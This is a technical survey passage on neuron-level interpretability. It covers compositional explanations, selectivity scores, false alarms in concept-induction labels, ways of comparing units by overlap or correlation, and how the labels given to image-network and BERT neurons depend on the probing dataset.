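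For each neuron, Mu and Andreas then measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs where that neuron was active. Accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU in the image network (r = 0.31), but lower for such neurons in the language model (r = −0.60). They attribute the difference to the available concepts. Objects and surfaces are relevant to recognizing a place, whereas a rule about single words is too crude to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A neuron that such a rule describes well is therefore probably relying on a spurious correlation.

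This is plausible, but the zero threshold makes the IoU scores harder to compare. A formula that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. That share is always 0.5% in the image network, but it varies from 5% upwards in the language model. Neuron 473 has an IoU of 0.586, one of the highest reported, for a formula that amounts to "the premise contains a noun, and the hypothesis doesn't contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'". This is true of most sentence pairs, and Mu and Andreas call the neuron unclear. How often a neuron fires also affects the accuracy measured for it, since the accuracy for a neuron that is nearly always active will be close to the model's average. Some of the correlation could therefore come from firing rates.

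### Do longer formulas explain more?

A higher maximum length can't lower the best IoU, because the search can always keep a shorter formula. Some of the extra concepts barely raise it. For unit 0 of the ResNet-18, "reception OR work surface OR bar" has an IoU of 0.106, and adding seven more terms raises this only to 0.107.

In other cases the score rises while the description gets worse. Mu and Andreas describe unit 32 as responding to red things, and its best single label is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. Using ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.069, but the formula is a list that includes fire stations, bullrings, boxing rings, telephone booths and buses, and no longer contains "red". This is probably because red covers many pixels outside the unit's small mask, while a list of rare things that are often red comes closer to the mask's size.

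In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) compared the two kinds of label on the same type of network, then extended the method to several activation ranges. They warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. These are their averages over units, with precision and recall defined as before but counted in pixels.

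| | One concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Precision | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Recall | 0.15 | 0.18 |

IoU rises by more than half, though precision and recall barely change. This can happen because IoU = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1), which, for a given average of precision and recall, is highest when the two are equal. A label with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.05 has an IoU of 0.04, whereas a label with 0.15 for both has 0.08. Precision and recall also vary less between units when labels have three concepts instead of one, so much of the gain probably comes from formulas that cover an area closer in size to the unit's mask. Even with three concepts, an average of 85% of a unit's mask lies outside the area its formula covers.

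Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) propose a different score in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*. They take the images that contain what the formula describes and measure the share in which the unit's mask overlaps it at all. This is a form of recall that ignores how much of the area the unit covers. On a ResNet-18, three-concept formulas scored higher than single concepts on IoU for 99.8% of units, but on Detection Accuracy for only 43%.

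However, Detection Accuracy has the opposite bias. If a unit responds to 80% of bullrings and 60% of tennis courts, "bullring OR tennis court" scores lower than "bullring" alone, although the combined label describes the unit more fully. Makinwa and colleagues also favour their score because it tracks the network's accuracy more closely than IoU does. This argument is open to doubt because, in the language model, the neurons that formulas described best were associated with the worst accuracy.

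They had more success using Detection Accuracy only to decide when to stop adding concepts. With this rule, 245 of the 512 units kept a single concept. On inspection, they judged that concept a fair summary of the longer formula for 179 of the 245, so for these units the extra terms added little.

Even among a thousand single labels, one may fit a neuron by chance, and the risk is greater with billions of formulas. A fairer comparison would score both kinds of label on images not used in the search.

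### Patterns without a name

A formula that joins unrelated words with OR can describe either a polysemantic unit or a single concept that the dataset lacks. Mu and Andreas found that the images for the unit labeled "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" all contain vertical rails. Broden lacks that concept, so the search could only approximate it by listing things that often have vertical rails. Mu and Andreas judged another unit, whose label "bookcase OR fire station OR book" has the same form, to be polysemantic.

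Nobody can tell from the formula alone which description is right, so the 31% figure depends on what two researchers could see in the images. It would be too high if they missed some shared patterns and too low if they saw patterns that weren't there. La Rosa and colleagues, who repeated this kind of inspection, describe their own counts as subjective and only indicative.

One remedy is to add the missing concept. With the framework in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, a researcher can read a formula, add a phrase such as "vertical rails" to the concept list, and search again using masks that a segmentation model generates for it. If the new phrase replaces the concepts in the formula and scores higher, that supports the idea that the neuron responds to a pattern they share. The automatic masks seem good enough for this. For the highest activations of a ResNet-18,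 formulas based on them had a mean IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on human annotations.

Formulas can fit far better when the vocabulary covers everything a network receives. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) applied the method to a small network that lands a simulated spacecraft using eight input numbers. One neuron matched "left leg in contact AND right leg in contact" with an IoU of 0.984.

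### Finding the best formula for certain

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates that score poorly at first but would score well after another step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those that use each concept at most once and add concepts one at a time.

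Their method calculates how high a formula's IoU could be without comparing the formula with the mask pixel by pixel. The mask's size is fixed, so IoU depends only on how many of the formula's pixels lie inside the mask and how many lie outside. The algorithm can calculate exactly how each connective affects these counts for pixels that carry one label, but it can only calculate a range for pixels that carry several. If A covers 300 of the mask's multi-label pixels and B covers 200, then "A OR B" covers between 300 and 500, depending on how much they overlap.

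The search then proceeds as follows:

1. For each concept, calculate an upper and a lower limit on the IoU of the formulas that could grow from it.
2. Take the candidate with the highest upper limit. If it is unfinished, extend it with every concept and connective and calculate limits for the results. If it is finished, compute its exact IoU.
3. Discard every candidate whose upper limit is below a score that some other candidate is guaranteed to reach.
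4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidates remain.

Suppose a mask has 5,000 pixels, and a formula covers 800 of them plus 3,000 outside. Its IoU is 800/8,000, or 0.10. If the two most helpful remaining concepts could add at most 500 pixels inside the mask, no extension that adds two concepts with OR can have an IoU above 1,300/8,000, or about 0.16. If another formula is sure to reach 0.17, the algorithm can drop all these extensions without scoring them. It calculates separate limits for extensions that use the other connectives. Because an upper limit is never too low, the algorithm never drops the best formula.

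On Broden, the algorithm calculated limits on the IoU of over 100 million candidate formulas per ResNet-18 unit but needed the exact IoU of only 47 on average. The search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. The algorithm is slower for units that no formula fits well, and for data such as text, where nearly every input has several labels.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared its results with those of a beam search of width five, allowing up to three concepts. Their count of missed formulas includes ties, where the two formulas have the same IoU but connect their concepts differently. The third row excludes these ties.

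| | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units where beam search missed the best formula | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| Share of these that were ties | 17% | 2% | 27% |
| Units where a higher IoU existed | about 7% | about 23% | about 28% |
| Mean IoU where the results differed, beam search | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mean IoU where the results differed, exact search | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.041 |

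Exact search improves the score only slightly on average, so beam search is a good approximation if only the score matters. But the two searches can produce considerably different labels. For unit 30 of the ResNet-18, beam search found "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.088, while exact search found "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. Mu and Andreas report the same beam-search formula for this unit. Their ten-concept version reaches only 0.089, which is lower than the score of the three-concept formula from exact search.

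A label from beam search can mislead a reader even when it scores as well as the one from exact search. In one case beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't test this. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels without suggesting that the unit ignores them.

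A higher IoU doesn't always make a formula easier to understand. For unit 39, the beam search of width five found "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", which suggests that the unit detects bedding. The formula with the highest IoU was "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", which suggests that the unit is polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had found this formula with their beam of ten. Whether a unit seems to have one meaning or several can depend on how many candidates the search keeps.

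## Comparing units by selectivity scores and by shared inputs

Once researchers have labelled the units in a layer, they often want to compare them. They need a selectivity score, which measures how well a unit's activation tracks a concept, to find out which of several dog units is most closely tied to dogs. They can check whether two dog units respond to the same pictures by comparing the units' activating sets, without using a label.

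### Object detectors in a scene network

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used the precision of a unit's top images to decide what it detects. Their network had the same design as AlexNet and was trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. The photographs were labeled only by scene, not by the objects in them.

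They had reason to expect object detectors anyway. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed objects one at a time, always choosing the one that least affected the correct scene's score, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs.

Each unit was labelled using the 60 images, out of about 200,000, that activated it most. Online workers looked at the regions of these images that activated the unit, named what the regions had in common, and marked the ones that didn't fit. The share that fit was the unit's precision, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above the cut-off of 75%.

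In the last convolutional layer, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit preferred a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of scene photographs, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for recognizing a kind of scene. This suggests that the network develops detectors for objects that help with its task, not just for common ones.

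The workers named each theme after seeing the same 60 images used to calculate the precision, so they could tailor the label to the images. As with the ten dog pictures, we can learn almost nothing about recall from the 60 top images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues partly addressed this by using the units to mark objects in 8,220 fully annotated photographs. They report that many units did this very well, and consider this strong evidence that the units detect those objects.

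### Six ways to score a unit

Gale and colleagues doubted that such units should be called "object detectors". They measured 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using only images that the network classified correctly. The table defines their scores for a category A, where μ is a mean activation.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Yes if every image of A has a higher activation than every other image, otherwise no |
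| Precision | Share of the unit's 60 highest-activating images that belong to A |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ of A − μ of all other images) / (μ of A + μ of all other images) |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of A's images with a higher activation than any other image |
| Recall at 95% precision | The same, but up to 5% of the activating set may be false alarms |
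| Maximum informedness | The highest informedness that any threshold gives |

No unit was localist. In layer fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, while 1,487 of the 2,239 units measured had a CCMAS above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in the whole study was 0.08, for unit 255 of fc7, which responds to Monarch butterflies. At least one image of something else therefore activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

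The scores also rank units differently. Here are some of the highest-scoring units, with precision measured on the top 100 images instead of the top 60.

| Unit | Precision | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|
| fc7, unit 255 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| fc6, unit 1199 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| conv5, unit 0 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| fc7, unit 31 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| fc6, unit 582 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Gale and colleagues compared four selectivity scores across units. The highest correlation between any two was 0.38, for precision and CCMAS, and the lowest was 0.09, for CCMAS and recall at 95% precision.

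### Why the scores disagree

Each score depends on a different part of the unit's activations. Precision uses only the 60 images that activate the unit most, though an ImageNet category has about 720 images in this collection on average. A unit that responds to only 60 unusual images from a category can therefore have perfect precision.

CCMAS compares averages, so a unit that is usually inactive can score highly without having any of the category's images among its highest activations. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on all 1,000 images of a category. On 720,000 other images, its activation is 31 for 1% and zero for the rest, which gives a mean of 0.31. Its CCMAS is (10 − 0.31) / (10 + 0.31), or 0.94. Yet 7,200 images of other things activate it more than any image of the category, so its precision is zero. A unit can also have a high CCMAS for unrelated categories. One fc7 unit scored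 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common category among its top images was orangutans.

Recall at perfect precision is fragile in the opposite way. It drops to zero if the highest activation comes from an image of something else, or from one mislabelled photograph. Recall at 95% precision is less sensitive to a single such image.

Informedness is recall minus the share of other images that pass the threshold. Each additional Monarch that passes raises informedness by 1/1,241, while each additional other image lowers it by only about 1/720,000. Lowering the threshold therefore raises informedness as long as each extra Monarch brings in fewer than about 580 other images. As a result, precision will nearly always be low at the threshold that maximizes informedness.

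The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responds to Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold show something else, but that figure must be slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other images, or about 65,000, pass the threshold, so precision, the share of passing images that show Monarchs, is at least 1.9%. The unit rejects at least 91% of the other images, so its precision is low largely because Monarchs are rare in the dataset.

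Gale and colleagues also judged units without photographs. They used an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activated a unit, then asked volunteers whether the pictures had a recognizable object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% in the output layer, where each unit stands for one category. People saw dogs in the pictures generated for one conv5 unit. The photograph that most activated the unit showed a retriever, but the unit's highest CCMAS was for computer monitors.

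### Bus detectors under another measure

The same study re-examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. It used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed a school bus, trolleybus or minibus. The table lists the GoogLeNet units with the highest IoU for "bus", one of two VGG-16 units that tied for the highest, and the GoogLeNet unit with the most buses among its top 100 images.

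| Network and training data | IoU for "bus" | Active on buses | Active on other images | Buses in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet, highest IoU | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet, most buses | 0.08 | 100% | 83.4% | 58 |

The GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had 25 bus units, which together would count as only one unique detector. Twelve of them had no more than two buses among their top 100 images. All the bus units had higher average activations on buses than on other images, so their labels reflect a real preference. But the unit with the highest IoU in this network had no buses in its top 100, so a score from one collection can be a poor predictor of behaviour on another. Network Dissection also scores pixels in Broden, whereas these figures count whole photographs.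 A unit that covers buses well in street scenes may respond even more to something that is common in ImageNet but rare in Broden.

### The case for calling them detectors

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that whether these units are detectors depends partly on how the term is defined. They mention a strict standard, which requires perfect recall with no false alarms, and a more moderate one, which requires some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. Even the moderate standard is demanding, because precision and recall must both exceed one half at the same threshold, so the unit's IoU with the concept must exceed one third.

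Some networks have units that meet even the strict standard. In earlier work, Bowers, one of the researchers, found units in small recurrent networks whose activations perfectly separated words containing a particular letter from all other words. Those networks had to remember several words at once, and Bowers argued that dedicated units kept the words from blending together. AlexNet processes one image at a time, so it may not need such units. The recurrent networks were also far smaller, which could explain the difference instead.

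Single ImageNet categories may be too narrow a test of whether a unit deserves the term "detector". ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, so a unit that fired on every dog and on nothing else would have low precision for any one breed, because the score would count all the other breeds as false alarms. This objection could apply to many of the units, but it is weak for the Monarch units because their concept is itself a single category.

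Low recall is also less of a problem if several units share a concept. Each of the six lamp units in the scene network responds most strongly to one type of lamp, so each should miss most lamps, but together they may cover them well. The VGG-16 unit's top 100 images also contain about 180 times as many buses as expected by chance, since buses make up 53% of them but only 0.3% of the photographs in the bus test.

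The best evidence in favour comes from ablation, in which researchers fix a unit's activation at a value such as zero and see how the network's output changes. Gale and colleagues cite a study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the corresponding categories more than others. They accept that this shows some selectivity but not that the units are detectors. That seems right for anyone who wants to tell from one unit whether a category is present. A researcher who wants to know which units contribute to recognizing buses can reasonably accept a weaker standard.

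### False alarms in a 64-neuron layer

A group at Kansas State University has measured hits and false alarms for labels that it generated automatically. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a ResNet50V2 to recognize ten kinds of scene and studied the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer. Their method, called concept induction, works as follows:

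1. Collect the images that bring a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum activation, and those that bring it to 20% or less.
2. Search a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that fits the objects in the high-activating images but not those in the low-activating ones.
3. Search Google Images for the resulting label and measure how many of the new pictures activate the neuron.

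The search ranks labels by *coverage*, the share of images in the two groups that a label sorts correctly. Coverage is a form of accuracy and has the same weakness for rare concepts. The label "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998 for neuron 58, but the neuron responded to only 3.8% of the new images for that label and 3.9% of the others. Labels therefore need to be tested on new images.

Dalal and colleagues confirmed a neuron's label if at least 80% of the pictures matching it activated the neuron, regardless of how many other pictures did. Twenty neurons passed, including neuron 0, labelled "building", which responded to 89% of building pictures but also to 72% of the rest. On a separate set of pictures, its activations for buildings weren't significantly higher than for other things.

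Their paper describes these percentages as the share of pictures that bring a neuron to 80% of its maximum, but that can't be correct. The crosswalk neuron's maximum is 10.90, so the 80% threshold would be 8.72, and its median activation on crosswalk pictures is 4.13. The later version, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), gives the same percentages as the share of pictures that activate the neuron, with no 80% condition.

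In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured false alarms at four thresholds, set as fractions of each neuron's maximum activation.

| Label and neuron | Label's pictures, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet (62) | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Crosswalk (1) | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
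| Building (0) | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Skyscraper (54) | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper (22, 54 and 63 together) | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold removes nearly all the false alarms, but it must also remove hits. Dalal and colleagues report hits only for activations above zero, but the earlier figures for the crosswalk neuron suggest that the loss is large. For that neuron, a threshold of 40% of the maximum is 4.36, which is higher than its median activation on crosswalk pictures, so fewer than half of those pictures pass, compared with about nine in ten at a threshold of zero. The buffet neuron may lose a larger or smaller share of its hits.

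The false-alarm rate is also easy to misread, because it is the share of pictures without buffets that pass the threshold, not the share of passing pictures without buffets. At 20% of the buffet neuron's maximum, the rate is about 12%, and Dalal and colleagues suggest that a network detecting a buffet at this threshold is wrong in at most about 12% of cases. But if 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet, about 123 of the other 990 will pass, along with at most eight or nine of the buffets, so the detection would be wrong at least 93% of the time. At 60% of the maximum, about eight false alarms would remain, and even if every buffet that passed at 20% still passed, only about half of the detections would be right.

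They also measured false alarms on 1,050 images from ADE20K, the source of the network's training images, after asking online workers to add missing labels. They conclude that error rates are no higher there than on Google Images. This is mostly true at low thresholds, but at 60% of the maximum the rate was higher on ADE20K for 18 of the 33 labels. The buffet neuron did worse on ADE20K at every threshold, with rates of 40.1%, 25.8%, 9.5% and 1.8%.

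This neuron's top-ranked label in the original study was "sideboard", which names the same piece of furniture as "buffet", but only 21% of the sideboard pictures activated the neuron. A search for "buffet" probably returns many pictures of tables covered in food, which would explain the difference. The hit rate is measured on the pictures a search engine returns for a word, and these may not match the concept the researchers have in mind.

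*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and image collection and also found high false-alarm rates. Half of the 64 neurons activated for at least 80% of the pictures showing their assigned concept, but these neurons also activated for between 23% and 78% of other pictures.

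A higher threshold might still leave a useful detector. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), a bathtub neuron responded to every bathtub picture and to 52% of the others. Its median activation was 4.79 on bathtub pictures, and its mean was 0.75 on the others. If activations can't be negative, at most 0.75/4.79, or 16%, of the other pictures can reach 4.79. A threshold of 4.79 would therefore still detect half the bathtub pictures and cut false alarms by more than two thirds.

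### Overlap between two units

Requiring several neurons to fire together also reduces false alarms, as the skyscraper neurons show. This works only to the extent that the neurons' false alarms occur on different pictures. If the false alarms were independent, all three neurons would fire on 0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516, or about 20%, of the other pictures. They actually all fire on 29%, so their false alarms overlap more than they would by chance.

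Sen Sarma and colleagues found six neurons with the label "snowy mountain", but the shared label doesn't show whether they respond to the same pictures or to quite different ones. A researcher can check by calculating the IoU of two units' activating sets, using one unit's set in place of the concept's.

Suppose two units each fire on 50 of 1,000 inputs and share 40 of them. At least one of them fires on 50 + 50 − 40 = 60 inputs, so their IoU is 40/60, or 0.67. This is far above chance, since two units that fired independently would share an average of 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 inputs, for an IoU of about 2.5/97.5, or 0.03.

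The IoU expected by chance depends heavily on how often the units fire. If each fires on a share q of the inputs, the expected overlap is q² and the union is 2q − q², so the IoU is about q/(2 − q).

| Share of inputs on which each unit fires | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.67 |

So two unrelated units that each fire on 80% of inputs have the same IoU as the closely matched pair in the example. An IoU between units means little unless the researcher also reports how often each unit fires.

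For example, two of the skyscraper neurons, 22 and 54, fire on 54.9% and 70.4% of pictures without skyscrapers, and both fire on 47.4%. If these figures all come from the same pictures, the neurons' IoU is 0.61, compared with 0.45 expected by chance. When the threshold is raised to 20% of each neuron's maximum activation, the IoU falls to 0.19 and the chance level to 0.14. At both thresholds, the neurons fire together only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as often as independent neurons would, even though the IoU differs greatly.

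### Why equal-sized sets hide subsets

A quantile threshold gives every unit an activating set of the same size. This keeps the chance level constant, but it also prevents one unit's set from being a strict subset of another's.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show animals, and 20 of those show dogs. One unit has high activations on dogs and another on all animals, and both have low but varied activations on everything else. If each unit's threshold lies between its high and low activations, the dog unit fires on the 20 dog images and the animal unit fires on all 100 animal images. The IoU of these two sets is 20/100, or 0.2.

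With a top-5% threshold, both sets contain 50 images. The dog unit's set must include 30 images without dogs, and the animal unit's set must leave out half the animals. If the animal unit's activations are highest for cats and birds, its set might not contain a single dog. If they are highest for dogs and animals that look like dogs, the two sets might be identical. The IoU could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and none of these results would show that one concept includes the other.

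The exception is a unit that is at zero on more than 95% of inputs. Its top-5% threshold is zero, so its activating set can contain fewer than 50 images. Researchers who work with such units should check the set sizes instead of assuming they are equal.

Even when thresholds allow one unit's set to be a subset of another's, IoU alone can't show that it is. The dog and animal units have an IoU of 0.2, but so do two sets of 60 images that share 20. Reporting the overlap as a share of each set is more informative. The overlap is 100% of the dog unit's set and 20% of the animal unit's, which shows that the dog unit is narrower. Researchers can use these shares to arrange units from broad to narrow.

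Using the same absolute threshold for every unit causes a different problem. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, its activations double but the network's output stays the same. A threshold of 5 would then select different inputs. A threshold of zero, or one set at a fixed fraction of the neuron's maximum activation, avoids this and still allows the sets of selected inputs to differ in size between units.

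### Matching units by overlap

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses a threshold of zero to compare layers of ReLU networks with the same architecture. Comparing weights directly is unreliable because neurons can be reordered or rescaled without affecting the output. The method instead records the set of sample inputs that activate each neuron and defines the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the IoU of their sets.

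Comparing long lists of inputs for every pair of units is slow, so the method uses MinHash, which in effect shuffles the inputs and records the first one that activates each unit. For the two units that share 40 of 60 inputs, each of the 60 is equally likely to come first, and 40 of them activate both units. The probability that both units have the same first input is therefore 40/60, which is their IoU. Repeating the shuffle 200 times would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.03.

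The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each neuron in one layer with one in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. This gives both a list of matched neurons and a distance between the two layers. Because the threshold is zero, many neurons may fire on a large share of inputs, which could make unrelated neurons look fairly similar. Comparing each IoU with its chance level would make the matches easier to judge.

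### Matching units by correlation

Most other methods skip the threshold and match units by the Pearson correlation of their activations. *Convergent Learning* (2015) computed correlations between units of separately trained networks across 5,000 images and every position in each unit's map, which gives about 15 million values per unit in the first convolutional layer. It also tried mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships, but the plots of paired activations looked simple enough for correlation to suffice.

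The method can also compare very different kinds of network. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matches units in an image generator with units in an image classifier. The generator produces pictures from random noise, the classifier receives those pictures, and the researchers correlate the two networks' activations at corresponding positions. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the approach to language models and keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. Its example pairs activate strongly on the same inputs, so correlation and overlap can lead to the same matches.

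Rescaling a unit doesn't change its correlation with another unit, and the chance level of correlation is zero however often the units fire. But correlation can give a few extreme inputs too much weight. Suppose two units have unrelated activations with a standard deviation of 1 on 999 inputs, and both jump to about 100 on one more input. Their correlation is about 0.91, though their top-5% sets overlap barely more than chance. Conversely, two units can fire on the same 50 inputs but rank them in opposite orders, which lowers their correlation and leaves their IoU at 1. The better measure depends on whether the researcher cares about how strongly units respond or only about which inputs pass the threshold.

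Correlation also can't show that one unit's inputs are a subset of another's, because it is the same in both directions. If the dog and animal units output 1 for yes and 0 for no, their correlation is 0.43, but one would also expect a similar value from two units that overlap only partly.

Both measures require a rule for which units may pair. *Convergent Learning* compared one-to-one matching with a looser rule that lets several units share the same best match. The looser rule favours large layers. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives the example of a six-unit network that seems highly similar to each of two smaller networks under the looser rule, but is only 50% correlated with them under a stricter one. One-to-one matching has the opposite drawback when one network divides a concept among more units than another does. If one network has six units for snowy mountains and the other has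 two, four of the six must pair with units for something else or remain unmatched.

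## BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

A unit's label, its selectivity scores and its overlap with other units all depend on the probing dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the same units on four text datasets to find out how much the labels depend on the dataset. A unit that seemed to detect one thing on one dataset often seemed to detect something else on another. The researchers also found patterns in random directions, which are random mixtures of units, as often as in individual units.

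### The experiment

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Each of its layers represents text as embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues took sentence embeddings from the final layer and treated each position in the list as a neuron.

The sentences came from Quora Question Pairs (questions posted on Quora), QNLI (questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia), Wikipedia itself, and BookCorpus (novels). From each collection, the researchers picked the sentences with the highest values on a coordinate. They then annotated each set themselves, looking for a pattern that its sentences shared.

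Picking the top sentences from each collection amounts to setting a separate threshold for each collection. Suppose a coordinate ranges from 0 to 2 on novels and from 3 to 6 on Wikipedia. Even the top sentences from the novels then have lower activations than any Wikipedia sentence, but an annotator who sees only the sentences can't tell.

The paper's main example is coordinate 221, whose top sentences suggested a different pattern in each of three collections. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the descriptions confident and mutually incompatible. This is slightly stronger than the original paper, where the readings are tentative and the third pattern isn't named. The descriptions also don't contradict each other, since a unit could respond to all three patterns. But someone who had read only one collection would have had no reason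 to suspect the other two patterns.

Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The average would be 1 if every neuron stood for the same concept in all four datasets, and 4 if every neuron showed a different pattern in each.

### Random directions and random sentences

People can see patterns where there are none, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also needed to know how often annotators would do this. They compared three kinds of set and counted the sets in which both annotators found a pattern. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the last column below gives 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

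| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a single coordinate | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Highest in a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

The 25 coordinate sets came from all four collections (5, 8, 6 and 6), so the study provides little evidence about any one collection.

The comparison shows that sentences at the top of a ranking have more in common than sentences drawn at random, so the annotators didn't imagine most of the patterns. But they probably imagined some. If the two annotators judged independently, a joint rate of 14% means that each saw a pattern in about 37% of the random sets.

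Random directions also yield patterns, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a coordinate is special. With samples this small, the true rates for coordinates and random directions could still differ by about 20 percentage points either way. Real coordinates could therefore have a modest advantage, but not a large one like the gap between either group and the random sentences.

### Why each collection has its own pattern

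Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the shape of BERT's embedding space and to the fact that common text datasets each cover only a small part of the possible sentences in English. Sentences from different datasets occupy separate regions of the space, and nearby sentences within a region tend to be similar. The annotators' readiness to see patterns adds to the effect.

If the embeddings were points on a map, the Quora questions would form one cloud and the novels another, and a coordinate would measure how far north a point lies. The northernmost questions might all be about visas, and the northernmost sentences from the novels might all be about storms. An annotator would call the coordinate a visa detector on one dataset and a storm detector on the other, though it measures neither. A random direction, such as east-south-east, would pick out different edges of the clouds, and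 the sentences at each edge would also resemble each other.

The map makes the effect look more inevitable than it is, because a real embedding has hundreds of dimensions. If the points were spread evenly in all of them, as in a spherical normal distribution with a variance of 1 per dimension, the squared distance between two random points would average 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. For two points with the same value on one coordinate, it would average 2(d − 1). With 768 dimensions, as in the smaller of the two original BERT models, these averages are 1,536 and 1,534, so the top sentences would be hardly any closer to each other than to the rest. The illusion can therefore arise only if the embeddings are clumped together or vary mainly along a few directions.

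On this account, a local pattern holds only within one region of the space, while a global pattern holds for sentences from any source. In the example, moving north among the questions leads to ones about visas, but sentences about visas elsewhere on the map need not be far north. Top-activating examples from a single collection can't distinguish local patterns from global ones.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity. On this view, coordinate 221 responds to several things, and each collection happens to contain many examples of a different one. If so, the few sentences about visas in the novels should also have high values on the coordinate, whereas they needn't if the pattern is local.

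### Image labels also depend on the dataset

The readings of BERT relied on a few people's impressions of a few sentences. In image networks, labels assigned by a fixed rule also change with the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained to classify places, once with images from ADE20K and once with Pascal, both of which are part of Broden. Here are five of the 123 units that passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets.

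| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

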